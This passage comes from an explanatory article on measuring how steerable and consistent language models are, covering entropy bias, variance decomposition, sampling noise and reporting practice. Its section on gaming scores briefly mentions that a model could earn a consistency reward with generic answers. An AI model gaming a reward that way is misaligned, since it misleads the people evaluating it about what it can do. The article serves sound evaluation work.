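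The same error makes a model look more controllable than it is. Suppose a tester collects ten stories for each of the four seasonal instructions. The entropy within each instruction is estimated from ten stories and the total entropy from forty, so the within-instruction estimate is further below its true value. Subtracting it from the total gives an estimate of about 0.19 bits of mutual information for this random model, although the true value is zero. *Information-theoretic analysis of realistic odor plumes*, a study of how animals might locate a smell, describes the same upward bias.

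Miller–Madow works best when every category appears many times, which rarely happens with ideas or meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they haven't seen from the number they have seen only once. The ten metaphors about time in an earlier example contained five ideas, four of which appeared once. The estimated coverage is 1 − 4/10 = 60%, which implies a total of about 5/0.6 ≈ 8.3 ideas. Adjusting the entropy for this coverage raises it from 1.77 to 2.65 bits, and the effective number of ideas from 3.4 to 6.3.

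McCabe and colleagues compared ordinary and adjusted estimates from ten answers with a reference estimate from 100 answers that also used the model's probabilities. Their version of the adjustment had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The reference was itself an estimate, but the size of the correction shows that ten samples give little information about rare answers.

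### Why one answer per prompt isn't enough

With only one answer per prompt, a tester can't tell whether scores differ because of the prompt or because of sampling noise. Model A's first story for each target scored 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. From these scores alone, a tester would find a perfect correlation between requested and actual formality, even though the differences may be due entirely to chance.

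Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, faced this problem in a study of how much harmless changes to a question affect a model's accuracy. They added typos, stray punctuation, personas and paraphrases to benchmark questions, then split the variance in correctness:

variance in correctness = variance between questions + average variance between versions of the same question

*Brittleness* is the second part's share of the total. It was about half in most of the models with downloadable weights and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single change altered the ranking of six models in 63% of cases.

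Each version ran only once, so the second part also contains sampling noise, and Romanou and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the changes. The bound can be very loose. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 70% of the time, whatever the wording. With ten versions of each question and one run of each, its brittleness would be about 90%, even though wording has no effect. The noise was probably small for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran at temperature zero, but the results don't show how large it was for models that sampled at random. Running each version several times would have made it possible to measure the noise separately.

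The cultural-alignment study measured sampling noise separately, by running one wording with ten seeds as well as 30 wordings once each. For each of its twelve models and ten questions, it calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between seeds + variation between wordings) / variation between models

using standard deviations throughout. In 49 of 117 valid cases the ratio was above 1, so the noise exceeded the differences between models that researchers wanted to interpret as cultural.

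The models with downloadable weights answered the 30 wordings at temperature zero, which kept most sampling noise out of their variation between wordings. Their variation between seeds comes from runs at temperature 1, so the two figures describe the models under different settings. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ran at their default temperature throughout, so their variation between wordings includes sampling noise. A crossed design would avoid both problems by repeating every wording at the same temperature.

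Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no variation between seeds on any question. Anthropic's interface has no seed setting, so the study treats this zero as a lower bound on the variation, not as evidence of stability. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, the model changed its answer under 25 of the 29 other wordings. Repeating a single wording could not have revealed these changes.

You can measure sampling noise without a seed setting by sending the same request several times. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) did this with GPT-5.2 at temperature 1. The results varied 5 to 18 times as much between different ways of signalling a user's background as between repeated runs, so sampling noise couldn't explain the effect of those signals.

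### Ways to game or misread the score

Training a model to be consistent can raise the instructions' share of the variance without making the model more steerable. If training cut model A's spread from 0.014 to 0.002 without changing its averages, the share would rise from 0.29 to 0.95, but its stories would still miss their targets by 0.23 on average. The share therefore means little without the slope and the average error.

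Developers train models for consistency. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded models for giving similar answers to paraphrased questions and, for open-ended questions, rewarded nothing else. It also checked accuracy, because a model could earn the reward with consistent but generic answers. *Position* (2026) argues for more training of this kind, but says models should still respond to legitimate context while ignoring irrelevant changes to a prompt. Checking whether they still respond requires a test that changes the target.

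*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) uses *language share* to measure how much a robot's success depends on its instruction. Language share is the success rate with the correct instruction minus the success rate with a wrong one, divided by the success rate with the correct one. A robot that completes a task 90% of the time when told to do it, and 81% of the time when told to do something else, has a language share of 10%. Such a robot would also handle paraphrases well, because it mostly ignores the instruction.

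The equivalent check for stories is to compare each one with all the targets instead of only its own. Model B's average error then rises from 0.05 to 0.27, whereas model A's hardly changes, from 0.23 to 0.24.

A narrow range of targets lowers the instructions' share of the variance, as it did for the loose model earlier, but it can also make a model's average error misleadingly low. A developer could choose targets of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 for model A and report an average error of about 0.04, lower than model B's on the full range.

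Refusals can make a model look stable, because a hundred identical apologies would get nearly the same formality score. Excluding refusals can make the model look more steerable than it is if it refuses only the difficult targets. The tester should count refusals as failures when measuring adherence, leave spread undefined for targets with too few valid answers, and report the refusal rate for each target.

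Developers can also try many wordings, judges and settings, then publish the best result. Messing estimates that spreading a test over the factors that matter most reduces the scope for such selection by about 43%. Fixing the targets and wordings before collecting outputs would reduce it further. Finally, a low score doesn't prove that the model can't reach a target. Showing that requires testing enough varied instructions to satisfy a bound like the one Cheng and colleagues derived.

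### What to report

- The model version, test dates, sampling settings, system prompts and full text of every wording, with the raw outputs.
- The range of targets, and how well the scorer agrees with people.
- The number of samples for each combination, and the refusals and invalid answers for each target.
- The average and spread under the neutral prompt.
- The spread, the instructions' share of the variance, the slope and the average error, with intervals, for each temperature and system prompt.
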